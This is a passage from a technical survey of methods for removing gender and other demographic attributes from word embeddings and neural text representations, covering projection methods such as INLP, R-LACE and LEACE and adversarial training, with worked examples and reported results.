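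Gonen and Goldberg also repeated three WEAT tests, which compare career with family words, mathematics with arts words, and science with arts words. They used male and female first names to represent gender because both debiasing methods deal well with words such as "girl" and "brother". The p-values were 0, 0.00016 and 0.0467 after hard debiasing, and 0.000077, 0.00031 and 0.0064 for GN-GloVe. All six are below the usual threshold of 0.05, though 0.0467 is only just below it. The associations therefore survive both methods, but p-values don't measure how strong they are.

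Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that words may still cluster by gender because projection is guaranteed to work only for the listed word pairs.

The neighbour measure seems fairly stable. *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* trained 32 embeddings on each text with each training method, changing only the random starting values, and most words kept similar scores. The surviving bias is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But the neighbour measure and the measures based on similarity to gendered words often disagreed about how biased a word was, so a debiasing method can do well on one measure and badly on another.

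Vargas and Cotterell repeated the classifier test and found much less surviving gender information. Linear projection cut accuracy from 97.4% to 70.2% on word2vec and from 97.8% to 75.7% on GloVe. The neighbour correlations for professions fell from 0.740 on word2vec and 0.758 on GloVe to 0.675 on both. They neutralised every word and skipped the equalising step, which may explain part of the difference from the 88.88% accuracy in the original test. Even 70.2% is far above chance, so some gender information does survive, but how much depends a good deal on the debiasing and testing methods.

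### Are the clusters bias or meaning?

The most female-leaning words in the clustering test included "petite", "mums", "bra", "breastfeeding" and "sassy". The most male-leaning included "rookie", "training camp", "journeyman", "teammates" and "knee surgery". Several of the female words refer to women by definition, but the list of gendered words omitted them. Most of the male words come from sports reporting. "Rookie" and "training camp" would probably lie close together even if newspapers wrote about female athletes as often as male ones.

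One of Bolukbasi and colleagues' stated aims was to preserve associations within stereotyped categories, such as words about fashion or football. "Mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male, but they are similar because mathematicians study geometry. On this view, a high clustering score partly shows that debiasing has left the meanings of words intact.

Gonen and Goldberg worry less about stereotyped analogies or a concept's closeness to "he" or "she", which they call "party tricks", than about what a classifier could do with the clusters. A program trained on past hiring decisions could learn to prefer male candidates through words that only imply gender. If it learns to favour one male-leaning word, it will tend to favour the neighbouring words too, and the effect on a rejected candidate is the same whether those words are neighbours because of gender or because of sport.

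Whether the remaining gender clusters are a problem depends on what the embedding is for. If the aim is to hide gender from a classifier, any cluster that lines up with gender is a problem, even if it doesn't come from stereotypes. If the aim is to remove stereotypes, only similarity beyond what shared subject matter explains is a problem. The tests above cannot isolate that part, because nobody knows what an embedding with accurate meanings and no stereotypes would score on them, though it would surely be more than 50%.

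In *It's All in the Name*, Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) swapped male and female words in about half of the documents, chosen at random, and trained new word2vec vectors on the altered text. They also swapped first names, pairing 2,500 male names with 2,500 female names by frequency and by how strongly each name indicates gender. After these swaps, a neutral word should occur about equally often with male and female terms.

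The clusters were scored from 0 to 1, where 1 means they match the words' original gender leanings perfectly. Compared with ordinary vectors, swapping reduced the score by 58% on newspaper text and 39% on Wikipedia. A version of hard debiasing that used the same names reduced it by only 11% on newspaper text and 1% on Wikipedia. But on the Wikipedia vectors, a classifier still correctly predicted the original leanings of 88.9% of the words.

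This last figure casts doubt on classifier accuracy as a measure of bias. If the swapped text treats men and women nearly alike, much of what the classifier recognises must be subject matter. However, the swap was incomplete, because words such as "uterus" have no male counterpart and their neighbours can still reveal gender. Hall Maudslay and colleagues, Gonen among them, accept that removing every indirect association is "not necessarily the goal". They note that linking men with engineers or cars is a stereotype, but that a link between "engineer" and "car" may have little to do with gender.

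In *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?*, Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues (2020) tried to separate similarity due to gender from other similarity, word by word. They report that in one set of GloVe vectors, the second-nearest neighbour of "schoolteacher" is "homemaker". Their method, RAN-Debias, treats a neighbour as illicit if β, the gender share of the similarity, exceeds a threshold. It then moves the word away from its illicit neighbours and off the gender direction, while keeping it as close as possible to its original position.

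RAN-Debias beat earlier methods by at least 42% on a measure of illicit neighbours, but that measure also depends on β. In the toy space, "receptionist" counts as an illicit neighbour of "nurse" only if the threshold is below about 8%. The method can therefore miss the similarities that remain after projection.

### Removing word frequency first

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Hard Debias*, attribute the surviving clusters to a poorly estimated gender direction. Earlier research had found that the directions of greatest variation among word vectors reflect how common the words are, and that common and rare words occupy different regions of the space. If "boy" is more common than "girl", the difference between their vectors reflects frequency as well as gender.

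To check this, they doubled the number of sentences containing "boy" in a large body of text and retrained GloVe. The length of the difference vector between "boy" and "girl" changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for "man" and "woman", and its angles to the difference vectors of the other pairs also changed. Frequency clearly affects the gender direction, but a change of this size does not show that frequency is why the clusters survive.

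Double-Hard Debias removes a frequency component and then applies ordinary hard debiasing. To choose the component, one goes through these steps:

1. Subtract the average word vector from every vector and find the principal components.
2. Remove one component, apply hard debiasing, and run the clustering test on the 500 most male and 500 most female words.
3. Put the component back and repeat step 2 with the next one.
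4. Choose the component whose removal gives the lowest clustering accuracy, remove it from all the vectors, and apply hard debiasing.

The chosen component was the second for GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and the eighth for word2vec. The table shows clustering accuracy and WEAT effect sizes. Wang and colleagues also used first names to calculate the effect sizes.

| Test | Original | Hard debiasing | Double-Hard Debias |
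|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe: clustering, 500 words per gender | 100% | 62.1% | 55.5% |
| GloVe: clustering, 1,000 words per gender | 100% | 68.1% | 59.5% |
| GloVe: career and family | 1.81 | 1.55 | 1.53 |
| GloVe: science and arts | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| word2vec: clustering, 500 words per gender | 99.3% | 74.3% | 52.3% |
| word2vec: clustering, 1,000 words per gender | 99.3% | 79.8% | 56.7% |
| word2vec: career and family | 1.89 | 1.80 | 1.73 |
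| word2vec: science and arts | 1.57 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

Double-Hard Debias's clustering results look excellent, but the method uses the same clustering test to choose which component to remove. It also doesn't check that this component represents word frequency. On WEAT, which was not used to make that choice, Double-Hard Debias hardly improves on hard debiasing, and the association between names and career or family words remains strong under both methods. Wang and colleagues did not report results on the classifier test, which had been harder for GN-GloVe than the clustering test.

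Ordinary hard debiasing also scores much better here than in the original experiment, where clustering accuracy for the same number of words was 92.5%. One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues did not scale the vectors to length 1, so differences in length can influence how k-means groups the words, whether or not gender information remains.

Better evidence for Double-Hard Debias comes from a task unrelated to clustering, in which a program must work out whom a pronoun refers to, such as "he" in "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients". Wang and colleagues compared accuracy on sentences that fit gender stereotypes with accuracy on the same sentences with the pronouns reversed. For one type of sentence, the gap was 29.0 points with the original GloVe vectors, 19.7 after hard debiasing and 7.7 after Double-Hard Debias. For another type, the corresponding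 gaps were 15.2, 2.3 and 0.9 points. Scores on analogies and on sorting words into categories stayed close to those of the original vectors, except on one sorting test, where they were somewhat lower.

### Other directions, and curved structure

The gender direction comes from pairs such as he–she, while the clusters consist of words such as "nurse" and "captain", which may differ along another direction. Du and Joseph (2020) tested this in *MDR Cluster-Debias*, using GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia. They collected the 1,000 words nearest to "he" and the 1,000 nearest to "she", found the direction along which these 2,000 words vary most, and removed it from every word vector. Clustering accuracy fell to 53%, almost chance. A nonlinear classifier still predicted the words' original gender leanings with 80% accuracy, so an embedding can pass the clustering test and still retain this information.

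Du and Joseph suspected that the remaining gender information lay in curved patterns that no straight line can capture, so before the removal they re-embedded all the vectors with a nonlinear method meant to flatten such patterns. The classifier's accuracy then dropped to 51.8%, and similarity scores agreed slightly better with human ratings. However, names were still associated with career and family words (p = 0.00015).

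The practical gains were small. On the pronoun task, the gap between stereotyped and reversed sentences was 20.5 points with ordinary GloVe, 14.4 after hard debiasing and 13.9 with the full procedure. Accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative fell from 80.9% to 68.5% on one dataset but barely changed on another. Du and Joseph do not report the result for re-embedding alone, so it is unclear which step caused the drop.

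Perhaps hard debiasing removes too few of the directions that the gendered pairs supply. In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) removed these directions one after another from GloVe, word2vec and FastText, an embedding method that also uses parts of words. The first principal component accounted for about 48% of the variation among the pair differences, and the first ten for over 93%. Removing the first component brought direct bias close to zero, as expected, since direct bias is measured along a gender direction. WEAT scores, however, fell slowly and unevenly, sometimes rising again as more components were removed, and removing any single component made little difference.

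Meanwhile, the vectors moved further from their original positions and more of their nearest neighbours changed. Kresin and colleagues did not repeat the clustering or classifier tests, and WEAT has the faults described earlier. But their results agree with the first premise of the 2019 argument, that much of what makes a word stereotyped lies outside the directions that separate "he" from "she".

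Even the gender component that projection removes can return when developers average several embeddings, as they sometimes do to cover more vocabulary. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Gender Bias in Meta-Embeddings*, show that the average of two hard-debiased embeddings generally has a gender component again, because each was at right angles only to its own gender direction. Joining the two vectors end to end avoids this, but it does not remove the clusters. Removing those requires directions learned from the stereotyped words themselves, as in iterative projection.

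## Linear guardedness: hiding an attribute from every linear classifier

Gonen and Goldberg used a classifier to show that gender survives debiasing. The same test can define a goal for debiasing, which is to keep changing the embeddings until no classifier succeeds. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) pursued this goal for linear classifiers. They call a set of embeddings linearly guarded if no linear classifier predicts the attribute more accurately than always guessing the larger group.

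Nonlinear classifiers can often still recover the attribute, so linear guardedness is a limited kind of removal. It is still useful because the last layer of most neural networks is a linear classifier. One can train a network for its task, remove gender from the vectors that enter the last layer, and then retrain only that layer. Considering only linear classifiers also makes the problem simple enough to solve exactly.

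### Equal means

A linear classifier normally learns by minimising its loss, a number that grows as its predictions get further from the true labels. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) defines an attribute as linearly guarded if no predictor of the form b + w · x, where x is the representation, has a lower average loss than the best constant prediction. This must hold for every convex loss, meaning every loss whose graph never curves downwards. Logistic regression and support vector machines, two common linear classifiers, use convex losses.

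Belrose and colleagues prove that for a binary attribute this condition holds exactly when both groups have the same mean embedding. One half of the proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose that women's and men's texts have the same mean embedding, m.
2. A linear predictor's average output over a group equals its output at the group's mean. The average output is therefore b + w · m for both groups.
3. With a convex loss, the average loss of several predictions is never lower than the loss of their average (Jensen's inequality).
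4. Giving every text the constant prediction b + w · m therefore does at least as well as the linear predictor.

For the other half, suppose that the means differ. Let p be the share of texts by women, and let logistic regression start from the best constant prediction, which gives every text a probability p of being by a woman. The slope of the loss with respect to the weights w is then

−p(1 − p)(m_women − m_men)

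This is not zero, so a small step along the mean difference lowers the loss, which means the embeddings are not linearly guarded.

The same expression without its minus sign is the covariance between the embedding and the attribute, when the attribute is coded as 1 for women and 0 for men. The covariance is therefore zero exactly when the two groups have the same mean embedding. If an attribute has more than two values, every group's mean must equal the overall mean.

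We will use one small example for all the methods below. Each text's embedding has two numbers, and the overall mean is (0, 0). The two numbers are uncorrelated, with variances of 4 and 1. Women wrote half of the texts. Their mean embedding is (0.8, 0.4), and the men's is (−0.8, −0.4). The covariance with the attribute is c = 0.25 × (1.6, 0.8) = (0.4, 0.2). To hide gender from linear classifiers, a method has to give both groups the same mean.

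Defining guardedness by loss is slightly weaker than defining it by accuracy, which Ravfogel and colleagues did in 2020. Suppose that three women's texts have the one-number embeddings −1, −1 and 2, and three men's texts have 1, 1 and −2. Both means are 0, so logistic regression gives every text a probability of 50%. But a cut at 0 sorts four of the six texts correctly, so a classifier chosen for accuracy would still beat chance. He, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that, even with equal means, a linear score can rank members of one group above members of the other more often than not.

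### INLP: removing whatever the classifier uses

Ravfogel and colleagues did not yet have the equal-means theorem. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works by trial:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute. Its weights form a vector w.
2. Subtract from every embedding its component along w. Every altered embedding then satisfies w · x = 0, so this classifier has nothing left to work with. (The vectors for which w · x = 0 make up the nullspace of w.)
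3. Train a new classifier on the altered embeddings and repeat, until no new classifier does better than guessing the larger group.

Each new w is orthogonal to all the earlier ones, so for a binary attribute, n rounds remove n dimensions. This resembles hard debiasing with several directions, but INLP learns the directions from labelled examples instead of taking them from word pairs such as he–she.

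In the small example, a classifier fitted by least squares has weights proportional to (1, 2). It gives the second number more weight because that number varies much less and so is a more reliable sign of gender, even though the group means differ twice as much on the first. Removing the component along (1, 2) moves the group means to (0.48, −0.24) and (−0.48, 0.24). They still differ, so INLP needs a second round, which removes the only remaining dimension. Removing the component along the mean difference, (2, 1), would have equalised the means in one step and kept one dimension.

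Ravfogel and colleagues first tested INLP on GloVe word vectors. From the 150,000 most common words, they took the 7,500 most male-leaning and 7,500 most female-leaning along the he–she direction, plus 7,500 neutral ones. They kept 30% of these words for testing. Before INLP, a linear classifier told male-leaning from female-leaning words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds of INLP, linear accuracy fell to 49.3%, but a neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%.

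The first ten rounds of INLP, which learns the directions it removes, reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 54.4%. Accuracy was still 80.7% after removing the ten differences between paired gendered words that Bolukbasi and colleagues had used.

INLP also did well on some of the tests that hard debiasing had failed. The overlap between k-means clusters and the words' original leanings fell from 100% to 0.31%, and none of the three WEAT associations between first names and stereotyped words remained significant (p = 0.855, 0.302 and 0.761). But the correlation between the leanings of professions and those of their nearest neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. Ravfogel and colleagues note that "chemist" may keep its male-leaning neighbours because they are other scientific professions. Linear guardedness requires only that the two groups' means coincide, so words can keep the same neighbours.

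On Bias in Bios, they applied INLP to three kinds of embedding and then retrained the classifier that predicts occupations:

| Embedding of the biography | Classifiers trained by INLP | Occupation accuracy before | Occupation accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of the words present | 100 | 78.2% | 80.1% |
| Sum of FastText word vectors | 150 | 78.1% | 73.0% |
| BERT | 300 | 80.9% | 75.2% |

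BERT's loss of more than five points is sizable, and 300 directions are a large part of its 768 dimensions. One reason for both may be that Ravfogel and colleagues aimed for more than linear guardedness. They trained each classifier on the biographies of a single, randomly chosen occupation, because gender can be unpredictable over all biographies and still be predictable among nurses. The other reason, as the small example shows, is that INLP removes the direction that best predicts the attribute, which is usually not the direction that needs to be removed.

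### R-LACE: one dimension is enough

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, treat removal as a game between two players. One player chooses a projection P that deletes k dimensions, and the other chooses the weights w of a linear classifier that tries to predict the attribute z from what is left:

min over w, max over P of Σ loss(zₙ, w · Pxₙ)

Training adjusts the classifier to minimize the loss and the projection to maximize it. The projection must hide the attribute from every linear classifier at once by removing only k dimensions, whereas each INLP projection is computed only from the last classifier. The user can search for the smallest k that works.

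If the classifier is a linear regression, the game has an exact solution that removes a single direction, the covariance c between embedding and attribute. INLP would instead begin by removing the direction of the best regression weights. In the small example, c points along (2, 1) and the regression weights point along (1, 2).

For logistic regression, Ravfogel and colleagues found no such formula. Searching among projections is hard because the average of two projections is usually not a projection, so a program cannot move in a straight line from one to another. A projection multiplies some directions by 0 and the others by 1. R-LACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure) lets these multipliers take any value between 0 and 1 during the search, as long as they add up to the required total. The program improves w and P in turn by small steps, correcting P after each step to keep it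 within these limits. The matrices it found were close to true projections.

On GloVe vectors, R-LACE reduced the accuracy of linear classifiers to almost 50% by removing one dimension. With INLP, they still scored above chance after 20 dimensions were removed. Nonlinear classifiers recovered the words' gender leanings with over 90% accuracy after R-LACE, so it hid even less from them than 35 rounds of INLP had.

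This result corrects the conclusion Ravfogel and colleagues drew from INLP in 2020, that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions in the embedding space. For linear classifiers, gender occupies one direction, and the others were an artifact of INLP. The directions derived from gendered pairs do not capture that one direction, since removing up to ten principal components of the pair differences had no significant effect on linear accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with the drop to 80.7% in the earlier experiment, because ten components of ten differences should span the same space as the differences. In both experiments, however, gendered pairs were a poor guide to what a classifier uses.

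R-LACE damaged the word vectors very little, lowering their correlation with human similarity ratings from 0.399 to 0.392. The WEAT effect size for mathematics and arts fell from 1.57 to 0.80, and the results for two other pairs of topics were similar. None of the three associations was still significant, though all were close, with p-values between 0.06 and 0.08.

The comparison on Bias in Bios shows how much removing more dimensions than necessary harms occupation classification. Ravfogel and colleagues took embeddings from BERT without further training, reduced them to 300 dimensions, removed gender with each method, and retrained the occupation classifier.

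| Method | Dimensions removed | Gender accuracy (linear) | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| R-LACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% |
| Always guessing the largest group | – | 53.5% | 30.0% |

Hiding gender from linear classifiers lowers occupation accuracy by 0.3 points with R-LACE and by 7.2 points with INLP. R-LACE lowers accuracy by only 1.9 points even when it removes 100 dimensions, so the choice of dimensions matters as well as their number. When Ravfogel and colleagues trained BERT to predict occupations before applying either method, neither lowered occupation accuracy by more than 0.2 points.

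The equal-means theorem, published a year after R-LACE, makes the search unnecessary. An ordinary projection that removes a single dimension can equalise two means only if that dimension is the difference between them, so one can find it by subtracting one mean from the other. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues had already proposed this method, called Mean Projection, in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), but they did not prove that it hides the attribute from every linear classifier. On the word vector tests, one such projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours. INLP had better WEAT scores, but Haghighatkhah and colleagues doubt that this reflects the removal of subtler bias, because most of INLP's effects appeared after it had already achieved linear guardedness.

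Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022) introduced spectral attribute removal (SAL) in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*. SAL extends the idea to attributes with several values by removing the directions in which the embeddings covary most with the attribute. For a binary attribute, it is the same as Mean Projection. Shao and colleagues report that SAL needs relatively few texts with attribute labels.

### LEACE: the smallest sufficient change

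Equal means are easy to achieve, since setting every embedding to zero would do it. Belrose and colleagues therefore looked for the transformation that equalises the means while changing the embeddings least. They call it LEACE, for least-squares concept erasure. A program can compute it directly from means and covariances, without training a classifier:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

The factors act from right to left:

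- **x − μ** is the embedding minus the overall mean μ.
- **W** whitens the result, which means that it rescales the space until every direction has a variance of 1 and no two directions are correlated. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings, W is Σ^(−1/2).
- **P** keeps only the part of the whitened embedding that is correlated with the attribute. For a binary attribute this is the component along Wc.
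- **W⁺** undoes the whitening, so that one can subtract the result from the original embedding.

In the small example, μ is (0, 0) and the covariance matrix is diag(4, 1), so whitening halves the first number and leaves the second alone. This turns c = (0.4, 0.2) into (0.2, 0.2), which points along the diagonal. P therefore replaces both whitened numbers by their average, and W⁺ doubles the first one again:

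W = [[0.5, 0], [0, 1]]

P = [[0.5, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]]

W⁺ = [[2, 0], [0, 1]]

W⁺PW = [[0.5, 1], [0.25, 0.5]]

LEACE thus subtracts 0.5x₁ + x₂ from the first number and half that amount from the second. For the women's mean, (0.8, 0.4), it subtracts (0.8, 0.4), which leaves (0, 0). The men's mean also moves to (0, 0).

The expected squared change is the average of (0.5x₁ + x₂)² plus the average of (0.25x₁ + 0.5x₂)². With variances of 4 and 1, this is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. Orthogonal projection along the mean difference also moves both means to (0, 0). But its expected squared change is the variance of the embeddings in the direction (2, 1), which is (4 × 4 + 1 × 1)/5 = 3.4.

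Orthogonal projection and LEACE both shift each embedding along (2, 1), but by different amounts. Orthogonal projection shifts it in proportion to 2x₁ + x₂, its position along the mean difference. LEACE shifts it in proportion to x₁ + 2x₂, the best linear guess of the writer's gender. This guess is neutral for the embedding (2, −1), so LEACE leaves that embedding unchanged, while orthogonal projection moves it to (0.8, −1.6). INLP uses the same guess as LEACE but shifts embeddings along the classifier's weights, (1, 2), so the means still differ.

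Requiring equal means determines which direction must be removed, but not where the embeddings end up. LEACE uses this freedom and can change the embeddings less than an orthogonal projection, which earlier researchers had assumed was best because it gives the nearest point within a chosen subspace. In an example from Belrose and colleagues, the first number of each embedding is 1 or −1 at random, and the second is the first plus the attribute, also coded as 1 or −1. Orthogonal projection sets the second number to zero, an expected squared change of 2. LEACE replaces it with a copy of the first number, which halves the expected squared change and reveals nothing about the attribute.

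LEACE is the best of all transformations that multiply by a matrix and add a constant. If every writer's attribute is known when the transformation is applied, subtracting each group's mean and adding back the overall mean works better. In the small example, this reduces the expected squared change to 0.8. In practice, a new writer's attribute is seldom known, and LEACE requires it only for the texts used to compute the covariances.

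On Bias in Bios, Belrose and colleagues compared the three methods on BERT embeddings. LEACE reduced the accuracy of linear gender classifiers to chance with a small change to the embeddings. R-LACE came close, but INLP did not. LEACE also ran about a hundred times faster than R-LACE. An occupation classifier scored 79.3% on the original embeddings and 77.3% after LEACE, or 78.1% when they refitted it. R-LACE caused a similar loss of accuracy, as one would expect, since both methods remove nearly the same dimension.

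The difference between LEACE and INLP in the number of dimensions removed grows with the number of groups. For an attribute with k values, LEACE removes at most k − 1 dimensions. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech, which had 18 categories, from BERT's word embeddings, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a linear classifier could still predict part of speech more accurately than by always guessing the most common one.

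Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) point out in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* that nonlinear classifiers can still recover the attribute after so few dimensions are removed. A minimal edit preserves the nonlinear traces of gender along with everything else.

LEACE changes the embeddings as little as possible, but this makes no difference to the predictions of a linear classifier that is refitted without regularisation, a penalty on large weights. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves that two projections which delete the same directions lead to identical predictions after such refitting. In the small example, the embedding becomes (x₁ − 2x₂) × (0.5, −0.25) after LEACE and (x₁ − 2x₂) × (0.2, −0.4) after orthogonal projection. Both keep only the quantity x₁ − 2x₂, and a new classifier can adjust its weights to either form.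 LEACE has an advantage if the classifier is left unchanged or refitted with regularisation. Holstege and colleagues instead choose among projections that delete the same directions to preserve the embeddings' covariance with the task.

### Where the guarantee ends

LEACE computes its means and covariances from a sample of texts, and it makes the means exactly equal only on that sample. He and colleagues point out that this guarantee does not automatically extend to new data. The means of new texts should differ only slightly if the sample is large and the texts come from the same source, but the difference could be larger for biographies from another country or decade. He and colleagues also warn against testing a linear classifier on the fitting sample, because it will perform at chance there by construction, whatever happens on new texts. Equal means over a whole dataset also do not guarantee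 that gender is hidden within one occupation, so they offer a version of LEACE that equalises the means separately for each value of the task label.

A linear model can also expose the attribute indirectly, through its predictions. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) asked whether someone could infer the attribute from the predictions of a classifier trained on guarded embeddings. They studied log-linear models, which compute a linear score for each label, turn the scores into probabilities and choose the label with the highest score. Logistic regression is the case with two labels. Embeddings have log-linear guardedness if no such model can predict the attribute from them better than a constant guess. Earlier work on INLP had assumed that the predictions of any later linear layer would then not reveal the attribute either.

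When a linear classifier assigns only two labels, guardedness roughly ensures that the labels do not reveal gender. Suppose that a classifier calls a review positive if a linear score is above zero. Someone who sees only the label can at best guess one gender for positive reviews and the other for negative ones. This rule is itself a linear classifier of gender with the same boundary, so guardedness implies that it should not work. Ravfogel and colleagues prove this for models that can express only two levels of confidence, and they also give a bound in terms of accuracy. If the two groups are equally large and no linear classifier beats a constant guess by more than 2 percentage points, the shares of women and men who receive a given label differ by at most 4 points.

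With more labels, the argument fails. Consider again embeddings of two numbers which are both positive or both negative for women's texts, and one of each for men's. If the texts are spread evenly over the four combinations, both groups have a mean of (0, 0), and no linear classifier can learn to tell them apart. Now let a classifier with four labels use these scores:

- A: x₁ + x₂
- B: −x₁ + x₂
- C: −x₁ − x₂
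- D: x₁ − x₂

For the embedding (3, 1), the scores are 4, −2, −4 and 2, so the label is A. For (−1, 3), they are 2, 4, −2 and −4, so the label is B. The highest score shows which of the two numbers are positive. Every text with label A or C is by a woman, and every text with label B or D is by a man, so the label reveals the gender. Each score on its own has the same average for women and men, but choosing the highest score is not a linear operation, and this step reveals gender. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that such a classifier exists whenever a set of straight cuts divides the space into regions that each contain only one gender.

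Ravfogel and colleagues then tested real embeddings, using R-LACE to remove gender from BERT's representations of Bias in Bios. On new biographies, linear classifiers predicted gender at most 2 points better than always guessing the larger group. Classifiers trained to distinguish two occupations revealed little about gender across 15 randomly chosen pairs. But when they trained a classifier to sort biographies into arbitrary labels that would reveal gender, four to eight labels were enough to recover it perfectly.

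These labels did not correspond to occupations, so the experiment shows how much a hostile designer could extract, and an ordinary occupation classifier may reveal much less. A four-label classifier followed by a second model that takes its label as input is in effect a small neural network, and neural networks could already recover gender from linearly guarded embeddings. The new finding is that a network's last layer, which developers usually regard as linear, can perform part of this recovery, and an occupation classifier with 28 labels has more than enough labels to do so.

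## Adversarial training: teaching an encoder to hide sex, age and race

Adversarial training changes the encoder itself to keep the attribute out of the embedding, whereas projection edits embeddings after an encoder has produced them. A second network, called the adversary, learns to predict the attribute from the embedding, while the encoder learns to make those predictions less accurate. Because the adversary can be nonlinear, the method could in principle hide an attribute from nonlinear classifiers as well as linear ones.

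Edwards and Storkey (2015) brought this approach to fair classification in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, using tables of data instead of text. They hid gender in census records while predicting income, and race in hospital records while predicting readmission. They also used an adversary to remove surnames from images of faces. Within three years, several groups had applied the idea to text.

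### Three networks and a reversed gradient

The usual design has three parts. The encoder h turns a text x into an embedding h(x). The task classifier c predicts the task label y from the embedding, for example whether a tweet is positive. The adversary predicts the protected attribute z from the same embedding. Training tries to minimise two quantities at once:

adversary: L(adv(h(x)), z)

encoder and task classifier: L(c(h(x)), y) − λ L(adv(h(x)), z)

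L is the loss, and λ sets the weight given to hiding the attribute relative to the task. Because of the minus sign, the encoder's loss falls when the adversary does badly. Without the task term, the encoder could hide everything by giving every text the same embedding.

Neural networks normally learn by gradient descent. A program works backwards from the output to find how the loss would change with each weight, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Here the adversary's weights must shift to lower its loss, while the encoder's must shift to raise that same loss. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) does this simply, by placing a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer passes the embedding forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back to the encoder. The rest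 of the training is ordinary. Ganin and Lempitsky wanted classifiers trained on one kind of image, such as synthetic ones, to work on another, so they used the layer to remove differences between the two kinds from the embeddings, not to make the classifiers fairer.

To follow one training step, suppose that a woman wrote a positive tweet and that its embedding is (1, 1). The task classifier has the weights (1, 0) and the adversary (0, 1), and both are logistic regressions. Let λ and the step size be 1, and let the program move the embedding directly. (A real program changes the encoder's internal weights, which all texts share, and takes much smaller steps.)

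1. **Forward pass.** Both classifiers compute a score of 1, which logistic regression turns into a probability of 73%. The task classifier thus gives "positive" 73%, and the adversary gives "woman" 73%.
2. **Backward pass.** Each classifier's gradient with respect to the embedding is (0.73 − 1) times its weights. That is (−0.27, 0) for the task classifier and (0, −0.27) for the adversary. The reversal layer turns the second into (0, 0.27).
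3. **Encoder update.** Subtracting both gradients moves the embedding to (1.27, 0.73). With their old weights, the task classifier would now give "positive" 78% and the adversary would give "woman" only 68%.
4. **Classifier updates.** In the same step, both classifiers adjust their own weights to predict better. The adversary's weights become (0.27, 1.27), and with these it gives "woman" 78% on the new embedding.

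The adversary ends the step more confident than it began, although the encoder moved in the right direction. Hiding the attribute takes many such steps, and the two networks have to improve at similar rates. Edwards and Storkey point out that the encoder gets almost no gradient from a very good adversary and a useless gradient from a very bad one. In the example, an adversary that gave "woman" a probability of 99.9% would have produced a gradient of only 0.001. Edwards and Storkey updated the two networks alternately. They also tried pausing the adversary when its accuracy rose above 90% and the encoder when the adversary's accuracy fell below 60%, but this helped only sometimes.

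### Hiding the authors of reviews

Li and colleagues applied gradient reversal to Trustpilot reviews. In their first experiment, they trained a recurrent network to label each word's part of speech and adversaries to predict the reviewer's sex and age. Only 600 review sentences had part-of-speech labels, so they first trained the network on a larger collection of web text. Without adversaries, it labelled 91.4% of words correctly for reviewers over 45 and 89.9% for those under 35. With adversaries, it reached 92.3% and 92.0%, so the gap shrank from 1.5 points to 0.3. The gap between men and women started at only 0.2 points, too small to test whether adversaries reduce it.

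The network also improved on African-American English, which it had not trained on. Its average accuracy on song lyrics, subtitles and tweets rose from 71.7% to 77.0%. Li and colleagues suspect that the adversarial loss acts as a regulariser, keeping the network from memorising peculiarities of its training data. If so, the gains do not show that the network had previously relied on sex or age.

Their second experiment was about privacy. The task was to predict a review's rating, while the adversaries tried to predict the reviewer's age group, sex and country. The table gives the adversaries' accuracy on new reviews. The rating score is F1, which combines the share of a classifier's labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.

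| Training | Rating (F1) | Age | Sex | Country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attribute hidden | 40.1 | 65.3% | 66.9% | 53.4% |
| Age hidden | 40.1 | 61.1% | 65.6% | 41.0% |
| Sex hidden | 39.9 | 61.8% | 62.9% | 42.7% |
| Country hidden | 40.2 | 62.2% | 66.8% | 22.1% |
| All three hidden | 40.2 | 61.8% | 62.5% | 28.1% |
| Always guessing the largest group | – | 57.8% | 62.3% | 20.0% |

Hiding the attributes did not hurt performance on the task. Predictions of sex became almost no better than guessing, as did predictions of country when it was the only hidden attribute. Age was harder to hide. Country was easier to predict when all three were hidden at once than when it was hidden alone.

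However, these figures come from the same adversaries the encoder trained against. *Privacy-preserving Neural Representations of Text* (2018) warned that using the same adversary to train and evaluate the encoder risks overestimating privacy.

### Adversaries for word vectors

In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) gave the adversary the model's prediction instead of its embedding. If the adversary receives only the prediction, training pushes the model toward demographic parity. If it also receives the true label, training pushes the model toward equality of odds, meaning that among people with the same true label, both groups get each prediction at the same rate.

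They also changed the encoder's update. With plain gradient reversal, the task gradient can outweigh the reversed adversary gradient, and the update then helps the adversary. To prevent this, they subtract from the task gradient its component along the adversary's gradient. Hard debiasing applies the same operation to word vectors.

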